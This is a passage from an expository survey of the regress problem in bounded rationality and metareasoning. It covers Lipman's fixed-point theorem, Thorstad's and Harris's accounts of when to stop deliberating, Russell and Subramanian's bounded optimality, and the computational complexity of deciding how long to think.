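Going on to stage ω + ω leaves the same problem, because a new procedure can draw on stages ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, just as the earlier one drew on the finite stages. The modeller needs a stage so high that the stages any single procedure draws on have an upper bound below it.

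A fixed point exists if each procedure draws on only countably many stages, meaning that they could be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ended. Let ω₁ be the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals before it. Any ordinal below ω₁ has only countably many ordinals before it. The same is true of a countable list of such ordinals taken together, so the list has an upper bound below ω₁. Every procedure is therefore available at some stage before ω₁, and the union of those stages is a fixed point.

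Lipman proves the general case in the same way. He defines a history as a sequence of computations and their outputs, and shows that the number of possible outputs limits how many histories one procedure can generate. However large that limit is, there is a stage that no procedure's computations can reach. The options available at that stage form a fixed point, so later stages don't change them.

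These stages are steps in the modeller's proof that a suitable description of the agent exists, and the agent does not go through any of them. Lipman adds that a longer sequence does not make the resulting model harder to analyse.

### Why beliefs about beliefs are easier

Game theorists had already dealt with a similar hierarchy without going past the finite levels. A player has beliefs about the facts, beliefs about the other player's beliefs, beliefs about the other player's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that the complete sequence of finite levels describes the player fully.

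Lipman explains the contrast by comparing probabilities with the value of procedures. An event may depend on infinitely many levels, but its probability is always the limit of the probabilities of simpler events that depend on only the first n levels. For example, the chance that a fair coin tossed forever always lands heads is the limit of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is zero. The finite levels therefore determine all the probabilities.

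The value of an endless procedure can differ from the limit of the values of its shortened versions. Suppose the first computation costs 50 cents and each later one costs half as much as the last. An agent that runs any finite number of computations and then takes the $100 keeps more than $99, but one that runs all of them never takes the $100. If the modeller assumed that the agent's perceptions had no such jumps, and that each computation depended on finitely many levels, the finite levels would again be enough. Lipman sees no obvious reason to assume this.

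### What the fixed point establishes

Lipman argues that once the modeller has a fixed point, the options include every way of thinking further, so the only sensible assumption is that the agent chooses the option it perceives as best. Economists can therefore assume that an agent uses the "optimal" procedure without contradicting their assumption that its rationality is limited. Lipman's result is compatible with Mongin's opposite one because Lipman asks whether the set of options stops growing, while Mongin asks whether the best rule stops changing.

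"Optimal" here means best according to the agent's perception before computing anything, which Lipman calls its gut-level view. Suppose the primality test costs $10, but the agent is sure it costs $90. Testing then seems worth $150 − $90 = $60 on average, so the agent takes the $100. It has chosen what it perceives as best, although testing would have left it with $140 on average.

The theorem takes such perceptions as given and does not explain how they arise from the facts. Lipman considers this an important and difficult problem, partly because presentation can affect what an agent notices. In one of his examples, a player has a list of 45,000 strategies, and the first is never better than the second. The player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the second is instead listed in row 20,000, the player is more likely to miss the comparison and use the first.

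The proof is also nonconstructive, meaning it shows that a fixed point exists but not how to build one. An economist who writes down a set of options and a set of states cannot assume they form a fixed point. The proof does not give the agent a method for choosing, either. In the model, all costly thinking takes place within the options, and the initial choice of an option is free. That free choice plays much the same role as the intuition on which Johansen thought some decision must eventually rest.

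The set of options may not even have a best member. Suppose successive levels add options that the agent values at $119, $119.50, $119.75 and so on, approaching $120. Each option is worse than the next, so none is best. Lipman's assumptions do not rule this out. The agent could settle for an option within a cent of $120, but then it would be satisficing. A computer with finitely many programs doesn't have this problem, because a finite set always has at least one member that no other beats.

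Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent always has some uncertainty left. Even with a complete set of options, the agent lacks complete knowledge of its own thinking. Later work on logical induction and reflective oracles addresses this problem more directly.

### Is the limit a problem that anyone faces?

Conlisk knew of the theorem when he wrote his survey, and said it concerned a sequence related to his own. He still had doubts about convergence and about whether the limit would be realistic.

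Lipman's model contains an answer to Conlisk's other objection, that an agent unable to solve P is unlikely to be able to solve F(P). The agent only acts on how its options appear to it, which it can do however poor its judgment is. It does not have to find the procedure that would really serve it best. This removes the inconsistency that Conlisk saw in assuming optimal choice, but the model predicts very little until an economist adds assumptions about the agent's perceptions. For example, an agent that thinks for two hours and one that thinks for two minutes could both be choosing what they perceive as best.

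The doubt about realism is harder to answer. Thorstad argues that the effort needed to solve each further level grows rapidly, while the benefits soon diminish. He finds it increasingly implausible that problems at transfinite stages have much to do with the ones that limited agents face. Replying that only the modeller goes through the stages does not answer him, because he objects to the problem that results. The options at a transfinite fixed point can include endless procedures, which no person or machine could complete. His objection is weaker against the version that meets the three finiteness conditions, where every procedure stops.

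Thorstad separately objects to using a fixed point to judge whether an action is rational. Some theorists treat an action as rational if the best option in the complete set leads to it. Suppose the best option is to satisfice when booking a conference hotel, by taking the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles and meets a few other requirements. The traveller might then reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. On this view, the booking is rational because the method was, even though the traveller would probably reverse it on reflection. Lipman's theorem does not require this view, since it concerns how to model a choice, not whether the choice was good.

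### Deriving impossible worlds from choices

The 1991 model begins with the agent's perceptions, which nobody can observe directly. In 1999 Lipman began with preferences instead. He assumed that a modeller knows what an agent would choose after receiving any consistent set of information, and asked when those choices reveal a set of states, some of them impossible.

The method relies on framing effects, in which an agent chooses differently when given two logically equivalent statements. Standard expected utility theory cannot represent such an agent, because equivalent statements are true in the same states. Lipman therefore adds impossible states in which one statement is true and the other is false. The agent's choices also determine which impossible states the model must include. Someone who prefers the $100 to the box evidently thinks the box may be empty, so the model must include a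 state in which it is.

Simply adding every impossible state to Savage's original theory creates a difficulty, because Savage's axioms require the agent to have sensible preferences no matter which set of states it learns contains the truth. In Lipman's example, envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. Nobody can be expected to have sensible preferences after learning this. Lipman's own approach avoids the difficulty because it considers only what the agent prefers after receiving consistent information.

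The approach also gives Lipman a new reply to the complaint that such models require agents to solve a harder problem than the one they supposedly could not solve. Economists can describe a shopper with a utility function without supposing that the shopper calculates with it. In the same way, the states and probabilities now only represent whatever the agent does, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent manages the calculation. This reply removes the objection by giving up any account of how the agent reaches its decisions.

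Lipman proves that the representation exists only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. One is transitivity, meaning that if the agent learns at least as much from A as from B, and at least as much from B as from C, then it must learn at least as much from A as from C. This condition excludes agents with a fixed amount of time to think, so the 1999 theory does not cover a very common limit on deliberation. An agent with limited time might have just enough to deduce B from A, or C from B, but not C from A.

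It does not yet include computation costs either, though Lipman suggests that a modeller could estimate them by observing how the distinctions an agent recognises change with the available options. People should think harder when more depends on the answer, so someone who ignores the 10,000th digit when the box may hold $200 might work it out if the box could hold $2 million.

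## The case that the regress need not start

Mongin and Lipman both follow the regress upward to find out whether it settles. Other theorists deny that a rational agent has to start climbing. The philosopher Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem at all. Anyone who thinks there is one needs something like these three premises:

1. An action is rational only if it results from a rational decision procedure.
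2. A decision procedure is rational only if the agent chose it rationally.
3. To choose rationally, an agent has to use a decision procedure.

Together, the premises imply that every rational action requires an endless series of earlier choices. But the second premise is doubtful, because a procedure might be rational if it suits the agent's abilities and circumstances, even if the agent picked it up in childhood and never thought about it.

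Everyone stops deliberating at some point, so a defender of this view has to explain why stopping there is rational. One kind of explanation is based on the agent's own situation when it chooses. Another is based on a designer, who picks the agent's program in advance and does the optimizing for it.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad points out that satisficing doesn't stop the regress. A traveller who wants the first good enough hotel room still needs a standard for "good enough", an order in which to look at rooms, and a way to adjust the standard if no room meets it. People often deliberate about all of these, and deciding how to deliberate about them restarts the regress.

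Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, is to apply the same test directly at every level. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected utility, and likewise for ways of deliberating. The cost of deliberation counts in assessing a way of deliberating but not in assessing an action, so a rational way of deliberating can lead to an irrational action. Thorstad therefore rejects the first premise of the regress argument as well as the second.

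For the shopkeeper setting a price, the rational amount of study is two hours. But working that out takes more effort than it's worth, so the rational way to choose the number of hours is to guess, even though the shopkeeper's guess of one hour is wrong.

On this view, an agent can face many levels of decision problem without a regress, because it can settle one level without first settling the next. The answer at a high level may be to do nothing. Thorstad suggests that any twelfth-order deliberation would be too costly and unreliable to be worthwhile. He also thinks that people probably face only the first few levels, since they cannot act on considerations from higher ones. Even at the levels they do face, they may not need to calculate. According to an increasingly popular view of metacognition, people control their thinking largely by attending to feelings that arise as they think, rather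 than by forming beliefs about their own thinking.

Stopping is rational, then, because it has the highest expected utility, and the agent does not have to establish this first. That is enough for a theorist who wants to know whether a limited agent has a rational option, but it is less useful to an agent that wants advice. The shopkeeper cannot tell that guessing is better than calculating without some idea of what each would bring in.

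Level separation also allows more than one verdict on the same episode. Thorstad describes a mother who is so preoccupied with paying for food and electricity that she takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. In his view, she divided her attention rationally but took the loan irrationally. He thinks both judgments matter, because her family can reasonably blame her for the loan, but someone deciding whether she deserves help with housing might care more about how well she used her limited attention.

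### Every choice is already forced

Harris (2021) addresses a related regress in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*. People can be uncertain about which moral principles are right, how to act under that uncertainty, how to choose a way of acting under it, and so on. This regress would exist even if thinking took no time or effort, but Harris's solution relies on the fact that thinking takes time.

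He considers the proposal that people should reason up the levels as far as they can, and finds it far too demanding. In one of his examples, Baxter is heading to an important presentation, exactly on time, and notices a five-cent coin on the ground. It is not obvious whether he should pick it up, because the coin is worth very little but collecting five cents in two seconds is equivalent to earning $90 an hour. But Baxter clearly should not sit down in the gutter to think it through. In another example, Peter sees a child drowning in a shallow river and can save the child at the cost of his $300 shoes. If he reasons as far as he can, the child dies. By contrast, an official setting environmental policy for generations to come should deliberate for a long time.

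Harris accounts for these differences by treating further deliberation as one of the options. A person at a railway switch as a train approaches cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing also has a result. Harris argues that every decision is like this, since at each moment the agent must either decide or keep deliberating. Under the principle he calls "when forced, do your best", the agent should do the best it can at that moment, even if it would choose differently with more information.

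The same idea applies to deliberation costs. Baxter already has a rough sense that the coin doesn't deserve much thought, and can act on that sense without first checking its accuracy. Checking would be another option, and Baxter can decline it for the same reason. This starting judgment is like the free initial choice in Lipman's model, except that it can recur at every moment.

The principle's weakness is that an agent's best may be poor. Someone who always feels that one more minute of thought is worthwhile could do their best at every moment and still miss the presentation. Harris also admits that an agent that doubts the principle itself might face a new regress, but he replies that rival solutions have the same problem.

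### Where stopping rules come from

An agent that hasn't chosen its stopping rule may have a habit of thinking for a certain time, or it may have learned from experience which decisions deserve more thought. Competition may also have eliminated agents that thought too much or too little. None of these processes requires anyone to calculate the best amount of thinking, but they don't guarantee a good rule either.

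Conlisk thought that an agent could learn the best amount of effort only under delicate conditions. One condition is that the agent actually reaches that amount, which is hard even in a simple case. Suppose the shopkeeper sets a new price every month and tries one, two and three hours of study, which net $78, $80 and $79 on average. Luck typically shifts the monthly result by $20 in either direction. Trying each option for 400 months would take a century, and each average would still typically be off by about $1, which is as much as the difference between two and three hours.

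A shopkeeper who made this mistake and settled on the wrong option would lose only $1 or $2 a month. Competition might likewise drive out a shop that spent all week on one price, but it would be unlikely to drive out one that earned $2 less than its rivals. Learning and selection are therefore better at removing very bad stopping rules than at finding the best one. By Thorstad's standard, a rule that falls even $1 short of the best is irrational, although he allows that rationality could come in degrees.

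### From the best deliberation to the best program

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the optimization be left to the agent's designer. They began with the statistician I. J. Good's 1971 distinction between type I rationality, the ordinary ideal of a perfect decision, and type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

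Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality as a standard for each separate decision. An agent meets it if no other combination of computations and action would have turned out better. For example, a type II rational chess program with a time limit would examine exactly those possible future positions that lead it to the best move it could find in the time. But identifying these positions may take an enormous amount of computation. Good suggested a fairly simple method for chess, which Russell and Subramanian describe as far from optimal. They doubt that a type II rational agent could justify using such a method if the theory considers only one decision at a time.

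They therefore consider the whole program, which has to handle every situation that the agent may meet. An agent is boundedly optimal if it has the best program that its machine can run in its environment. The definition has four parts:

- The machine, M, runs a program one step at a time. A machine of limited speed can carry out only a limited number of instructions per step.
- The agent program, l, is one of the programs that M can run.
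- The environment, E, is a set of possible states, with rules that determine what the agent perceives and how its actions change the state.
- The utility function, U, gives a score to everything that happens in the environment over time. It expresses what the designer wants, and the agent need not represent it at all.

Let V(l, M, E) be the score that results when machine M runs program l in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will be in, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The best program is then

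l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, that makes V(l, M, E) as large as possible.

Time passes in the environment while the program runs. A chess program that thinks for too long loses on time, whether it was thinking about its moves or about how long to think. V therefore already includes the cost of the agent's own deliberation at every level, whereas Conlisk's problem F(P) leaves out the cost of solving F(P).

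A best program must also exist if the machine has a fixed amount of memory. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected tournament score. Nobody knows which program it is, and it may do little or no metareasoning, or thinking about how to think. It includes metareasoning if and only if the improvement in results justifies the computing time.

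Thorstad judges actions and ways of deliberating separately, but bounded optimality applies only to the program. The mother's loan would not count against her "program" if every other program she could run would do worse over her lifetime. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing a procedure for admitting doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

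### A machine that sorts mail

Russell and Subramanian used a simulated mail sorter to show that a designer can find such a program. The machine scans the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the machine jams. A signal announces each new letter, so the machine can avoid a jam by immediately acting on its best reading of the current letter or rejecting it.

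The designer has a collection of neural networks for reading postal codes. Each has a running time and a quality, which here is the probability of reading the code correctly. A program is a list of networks to run in order. The best list depends on the kind of time pressure:

- If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate network that finishes in time.
- If each second has a fixed cost, the best program is the single network with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.
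- If the deadline is random, a sequence of networks may be better than any single one.

An example shows why a sequence can help. Suppose a quick network takes one second and reads 50% of the codes correctly, while a slow one takes five seconds and reads 90% correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a rejected letter is worth nothing.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
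|---|---|
| Quick network only | 90% × 0.5 = 45% |
| Slow network only | 50% × 0.9 = 45% |
| Quick network, then slow network | 50% × 0.5 + 40% × 0.9 = 61% |

In the third program, the quick network finishes after one second and the slow one after six. The next letter has a 50% chance of arriving between those times, when the machine has only the quick reading, and a 40% chance of arriving later.

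Russell and Subramanian's simulation used 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. Accuracy rose from 59% after one second to 99% after five. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both did best when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher without extra computing power. It also handled less predictable arrival times better.

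The designer does not have to test every possible sequence. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence runs the networks in increasing order of quality. With 40 networks, this still leaves 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion, but dynamic programming can build the best sequence from the best shorter ones. The number of steps grows in proportion to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. Here n²L is about 1.3 million, which is very little work for a computer.

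These programs are optimal only among lists of the available networks, and a different kind of program running on the same machine might do better. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from.

### Doubling the time limit

For more complicated agents, they propose a looser standard, which they call asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if a machine that is faster by some fixed factor k would make up for all the program's inefficiencies. More precisely, let V*(l, M, n) be the worst score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically boundedly optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

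V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀, where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. Computer scientists use a similar standard for ordinary algorithms, where they ignore constant factors in the running time. Russell and Subramanian make the machine faster instead of giving the program more time because their programs control their own running time.

Under this standard, one program can handle any deadline without knowing it in advance. The designer finds the best program for a 1-second deadline, then for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The agent runs these programs one after another and keeps the best result so far.

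Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The program for 8 seconds gives a result at least as good as any 5-second program could. To finish it, the agent needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same holds for any deadline t of at least one second. The first time limit in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the limits up to and including it add up to less than twice that limit, so less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore always finishes that program before the deadline.

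An agent that doesn't know its deadline can therefore match a program built for the actual deadline if its machine is four times as fast, whatever the deadline is. On the same machine, it needs up to four times as long. If the separate programs are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is four times the largest speed-up any of them needs. In the mail-sorting simulation, the doubling program on a machine four times as fast beat the best sequence on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

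Doubling works without further information only if something else determines when the agent acts, as the arrival signal does in the mail sorter. If the result instead loses value with each second of thinking, the agent must decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, a quality of result at which it should stop. The right level depends on how fast value is lost and on how well the best program for that rate of loss would do, so the designer has to optimize in advance to find the level at which the agent will satisfice.

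They do not cover random deadlines that come without warning, where the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is a researcher who can publish a paper now or keep improving it and risk another researcher publishing first. Many real decisions about how long to think are like this, and doubling the time limit does not determine when to stop.

### When the default is bad

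Ending the regress is easy if the quality of the decision doesn't matter. Harris describes a rule that requires an agent to adopt, at every level, whichever lower-level rule allows the worst possible outcome. The rule always selects itself, so the agent never has to look for another one, but the agent will choose very badly. A default therefore needs some merit besides ending deliberation.

Thorstad, like Russell and Subramanian, takes that merit to be good expected results. A default can therefore be good even though it sometimes fails. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. They could avoid all such mistakes by never trusting a quick answer, but they would then spend a lot of effort checking answers that were already right.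 People also tend not to make the mistake when the puzzle uses different numbers, so a wrong answer here is weak evidence that they trust their quick answers too often.

Judging a default fairly takes a record of many cases, and someone has to deliberate about that record. This does not restart the regress, because a default can have good expected results before anyone has checked it, and an agent can review it occasionally instead of at every use. But an agent that never reviews its defaults may not notice when they stop working.

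The mail sorter, for example, could follow a simple rule of using the network that has a 90% chance of finishing before the next letter arrives. This rule does badly when letters arrive every three seconds or faster, but roughly matches the best single network when they arrive more slowly. A rule of using the network with a 50% chance of finishing roughly matches the best single network when letters arrive every two seconds or faster, but does much worse when they arrive more than five seconds apart. A sorter that had used either rule successfully for years could do badly after the volume of mail changed, even with the same program and machine.

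### Who pays for the design?

V accounts for all the computation the agent does but none of the designer's. The designer has to find the program, decide how long to search for it, and perhaps decide how long to spend on that decision. An optimal agent could therefore be the product of a wasteful search. Finding the mail sorter's program takes little computation, but other searches can take much more. Russell and Subramanian report a result by John Binder for a designer who can learn the probabilities of different deadlines only by looking them up one at a time. In the worst case, the number of lookups grows exponentially.

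The main reply is that the designer works out the program once and the agent uses it many times. Calculating the best number of hours costs the shopkeeper $4 and improves the result by $2, so it isn't worthwhile for a single price. If the shopkeeper sets a similar price every month, the calculation pays for itself after two months. Over 100 months it brings in $200, at a cost of 4 cents a month.

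But a program's faults also recur every time the agent uses it, so the designer of a widely used program has more reason to deliberate, not less. Suppose that after T hours of design work, which cost $4 each, a program loses $1/T per decision compared with a perfect one. If the agent will make n decisions, the total cost in dollars is

n/T + 4T,

which is smallest when T is half the square root of n.

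| Decisions | Best design time | Design cost | Loss from remaining faults | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | $20 | $20 | 40 cents |
| 10,000 | 50 hours | $200 | $200 | 4 cents |

If there are 100 times as many decisions, the designer should work ten times as long, but the total cost per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. So in this example, spreading the design work over more decisions helps, even though the designer has more to think about.

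The designer might also misjudge how long to work. With 10,000 decisions ahead, working for 25 or 100 hours instead of 50 would raise the total from $400 to $500, which is one cent more per decision. A designer whose guess is within that range could gain at most $100 by thinking further about how long to work, so guessing is reasonable if working out the answer would cost more than that. A much worse guess, such as 5 hours, would raise the total to $2,020, which is about 16 cents more per decision.

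The argument from spreading costs shows that the designer can often stop after a few steps without losing much. It does not eliminate the designer's regress, because an endless series of steps that each cost $4 would be unaffordable however many decisions the agent made. Stopping early without much loss depends on the returns to design work diminishing smoothly, as they do in the example. If a program were useless until the designer had a particular insight, stopping early could waste the whole investment.

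The argument also depends on the program being reusable. Peter may only ever meet one drowning child, so he could not make up for the effort of designing a procedure just for river rescues. But he can use a general habit of acting quickly in emergencies on many occasions, so the effort of forming it is spread over all of them.

### An agent that is its own designer

The separation between agent and designer is clearest when the design work ends before the agent starts. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn from experience which networks are best. They show that the resulting program will probably be close to optimal, given enough examples. If each learned network falls short of the best one with the same running time by at most ε, and each estimate of a network's quality is off by at most δ, then the program's score is at most

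ε + 2δ

below the best possible score. The error δ counts twice because the designer may overrate the sequence it chooses and underrate a better one. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, for example, the program loses at most 0.04, or four correctly sorted letters in every hundred.

This result assumes that the examples come from the environment in which the agent will work and that this environment does not change. Conlisk similarly requires a fixed target. The bound also leaves out the resources used for learning, which takes place outside the agent. An agent that learns while it works has to use its own resources, and what it learns may change the situations it meets later. Russell and Subramanian note that little was known about learning under such conditions.

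An agent that can rewrite its own program takes over the designer's whole problem. It must decide how many hours to devote to redesign, and it cannot use those hours for anything else. From the outside, V still covers all of this, because the redesign routine is part of the program the machine runs. A best self-rewriting program therefore exists for a given machine with a fixed memory and a given environment. But the agent cannot use this fact to find that program, and if it starts with a poor redesign routine, it has to rely on that routine to find a better one.

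It may also have fewer decisions to spread the cost over. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small may never settle on one best design, and will have to keep rewriting itself as each design becomes obsolete. In the numerical example, an agent whose design lasts for 10,000 decisions can bring the total cost down to 4 cents per decision. If the design lasts for only 100 decisions, the lowest it can reach is 40 cents, and it needs a reasonable estimate of how long the design will last to do that.

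## Is deciding how to think harder than thinking?

How much the regress matters in practice depends on how much effort each level takes compared with the one below. If an agent takes a millisecond to choose how long to think and then thinks for an hour, the choice adds almost nothing to the total time, and further levels hardly matter. If choosing takes longer than thinking, the agent may be better off just thinking. Conlisk suspected that F(P), the problem of how to solve P, is often more complicated than P itself, and Thorstad expects the effort to grow rapidly from level to level. Programmers who build metareasoning into software rely on deciding how to think being easier than the thinking itself.

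### Computations as actions

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with its own utility. Callaway, Gul and colleagues explain in *Learning to select computations* (2017) that Russell and Wefald's definition of a computation's value also accounts for the computations that follow it. It includes the improvement the agent can expect if it then continues in the best way, and the cost of every later computation. Later computations matter because a computation that is useless alone can make a later one useful.

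Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, turn this into a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. The state is the list of results so far. The actions are the available computations, which cost c each, and stopping. When the agent stops, it takes the option that looks best. If it has run N computations by then, its expected result is

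E[−cN + max μᵢ],

where μᵢ is its latest estimate of the value of option i. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses much the same formulation, and *Late but Valuable* (2026) applies the same stopping principle to language models that have to answer before a deadline.

Callaway and colleagues test their methods on a small problem of this kind. The dollar amounts below are not from their paper. An agent has to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. It wins $100 if it is right and loses $100 if it is wrong. It can buy up to three pieces of evidence at $1 each, and each piece points to a rise or a fall. The agent doesn't know how often the evidence will point to a rise, so it treats every frequency as equally likely. Under this assumption, if s out of n pieces point to a rise, the probability of a rise is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

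| Evidence so far | Chance of being right | Expected winnings if the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $0 |
| One piece | 2/3 | $33.33 |
| Two that agree | 3/4 | $50 |
| Two that disagree | 1/2 | $0 |
| Two against one | 3/5 | $20 |

Suppose the agent has one piece of evidence. A second piece cannot improve its prediction, because it will either agree with the first or produce a tie. If the second computation were the last, its value would therefore be −$1. But after a tie, a third piece raises the expected winnings from nothing to $20, a gain of $19 after its cost. The first two pieces agree two-thirds of the time, so continuing is worth

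2/3 × $50 + 1/3 × $19 − $1 = $38.67.

Stopping is worth $33.33, so the value of the second computation is $5.33.

An agent that treats every computation as its last would stop after one piece of evidence and lose this $5.33. Hay and colleagues call this way of deciding the myopic policy. They prove that it never keeps computing when the best policy would stop. In a version of the prediction problem that allowed up to 29 computations, Callaway and colleagues' method did 20% better than the myopic policy on average.

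Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing the true frequency would be worth $50, so the best policy would average at most 50 computations even if the agent could buy as many as it liked. It may run more in a single case, because two pieces of evidence can cancel out and leave the agent where it started, with the same reason to continue. The agent may then spend more than the decision was worth.

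Working backwards was easy here because the example has only ten possible states. If the agent could run 24 computations, there would be 325 states. If it also had five options to choose from, each with its own unknown frequency, there would be about 131 million.

### Three hardness proofs

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three common metareasoning problems are computationally hard. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves every large case of them in a reasonable time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

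| What the agent has to decide | Conitzer and Sandholm's example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide its thinking time among several problems | A newspaper has until 5 a.m. to improve delivery routes in three cities | NP-complete |
| Which option to evaluate first | A robot can test three sites for gold, silver or copper before digging at one | NP-hard |
| Which tests to run to identify its situation | A robot has to find out whether a gap in the floor is a staircase, a hole or a canyon | NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to each test, PSPACE-hard in general |

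The newspaper knows exactly how much it would save by working on each city's routes for a given number of hours. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, so one more hour changes the entire plan.

To prove that such problems are NP-complete, Conitzer and Sandholm show that anyone who could always solve them could also solve the knapsack problem, in which a traveller wants to pack items worth at least V dollars into a bag that holds C kilograms. Suppose that for each item there is a task that yields nothing for as many minutes as the item weighs in kilograms, then one point a minute for as many minutes as the item is worth in dollars, and nothing after that. The agent has C + V minutes and needs V points. Earning them takes V minutes, which leaves C minutes for the unproductive starts. The agent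 therefore has to find tasks that can together yield V points and whose starts fit into C minutes, which is equivalent to the traveller's problem.

The proof depends on those unproductive starts. If every task had diminishing returns from the beginning, the agent could give each minute to whichever task would gain most from it, and the problem would be easy. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that many algorithms do have a setup phase, and that others resume progress after a pause when they switch search methods. They also point out that knapsack problems are hard only in a weak sense, so a fairly fast method may exist when the numbers are moderate.

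These results measure how much harder metareasoning gets as the metareasoning problem grows. They do not show that it is harder than the thinking it controls. The newspaper can divide five whole hours among three cities in only 21 ways, whereas planning a route for a fleet of trucks can take hours. Dividing the time becomes difficult when there are many problems to divide it among. Deadlines do not make this easier. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) cites a proof that even a simplified version, in which an agent divides time among plans that each expire, is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm describe their results as a warning that the ideal policy is not always feasible, not as an argument against metareasoning.

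### A planner that can pause

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) compares deciding how to think with thinking itself. Its agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, using a planning program that improves the route the longer it runs. At each step, the agent can either make the move the program currently recommends or stay idle while the program runs a little longer. Idling may add to the cost, and the world may change in the meantime. For example, a Mars rover that plans for too long may still be in the open when a sandstorm arrives.

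A state of the higher-level problem combines the state of the world with the exact internal state of the planning program. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is the same kind of decision problem as the original and at most polynomially harder, meaning that the time needed to solve it is at most some fixed power of the time the original takes, such as its square or cube. Their method runs the planning program to the end, records every internal state it passes through, combines these with the states of the world, and solves the larger problem with a standard algorithm.

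This is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm. The agent here has a single program whose steps come in a fixed order, so it only has to decide when to pause. If it had to divide its time among many programs, it would have to consider every combination of their internal states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of programs.

Lin and colleagues still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for three reasons, one of which is the regress. A polynomial increase can be very large. For example, a world with 10,000 states and a program that takes a million steps give a higher-level problem with up to 10 billion states. Solving this problem takes much more computation than solving the original, so the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a still larger problem. If the number of steps were squared at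 each level, a 10-step problem would lead to levels of 100, 10,000 and 100 million steps.

Another reason is that the method may solve the original problem to find out how long to work on it. It runs the planning program to the end, and by then the agent has its plan and no longer needs to know when it should have stopped. Savage's bettor would have the same problem if he computed the digit of pi to find out whether it was worth computing. Lin and colleagues do not prove that every method has this defect, but they cannot rule it out without further assumptions about the program.

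Finally, the proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planning program will proceed. If it doesn't, it has to learn this from experience, which makes metareasoning even harder.

### Looking one step ahead

Because of these difficulties, Lin and colleagues use an approximation. At each step, the agent assumes that it will think for at most one more cycle and compares the expected result with that of moving immediately. It repeats the comparison after every cycle, so it can still think for a long time.

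Their planning program makes this comparison easier because it keeps an upper bound on the cost of each possible move and lowers that bound as it runs. The agent assumes that the next fall will be no larger than the last one. Suppose that move A has a bound of 50, which last fell by 2, and move B has a bound of 52, which last fell by 10. In the better version of the method, both bounds fall by the same random fraction of their previous fall. B overtakes A if that fraction is above one quarter, so the agent has a 75% chance of switching to B. If it thinks for another cycle and then picks the better move, it expects a cost of 46.75, compared with 49 for A. Another cycle is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the difference of 2.25. The time needed for this calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves.

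Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 100-by-100 grid where winds push the agent around. The table compares the expected cost of the agent's starting rule with that of a perfect plan that required no deliberation.

| Test world | Starting rule | Perfect plan | Results of metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winds, various costs of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | Better than every alternative tested |
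| Ordinary winds, various costs of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | Better than every alternative tested |
| Thinking and moving very expensive in the first cell | 979 | 113.5 | Good, because the agent left the cell before thinking further |
| Wind carries the agent off while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | Little improvement |
| The same, but with more ways to recover | 119.4 | 66 | Much better than without the extra ways |

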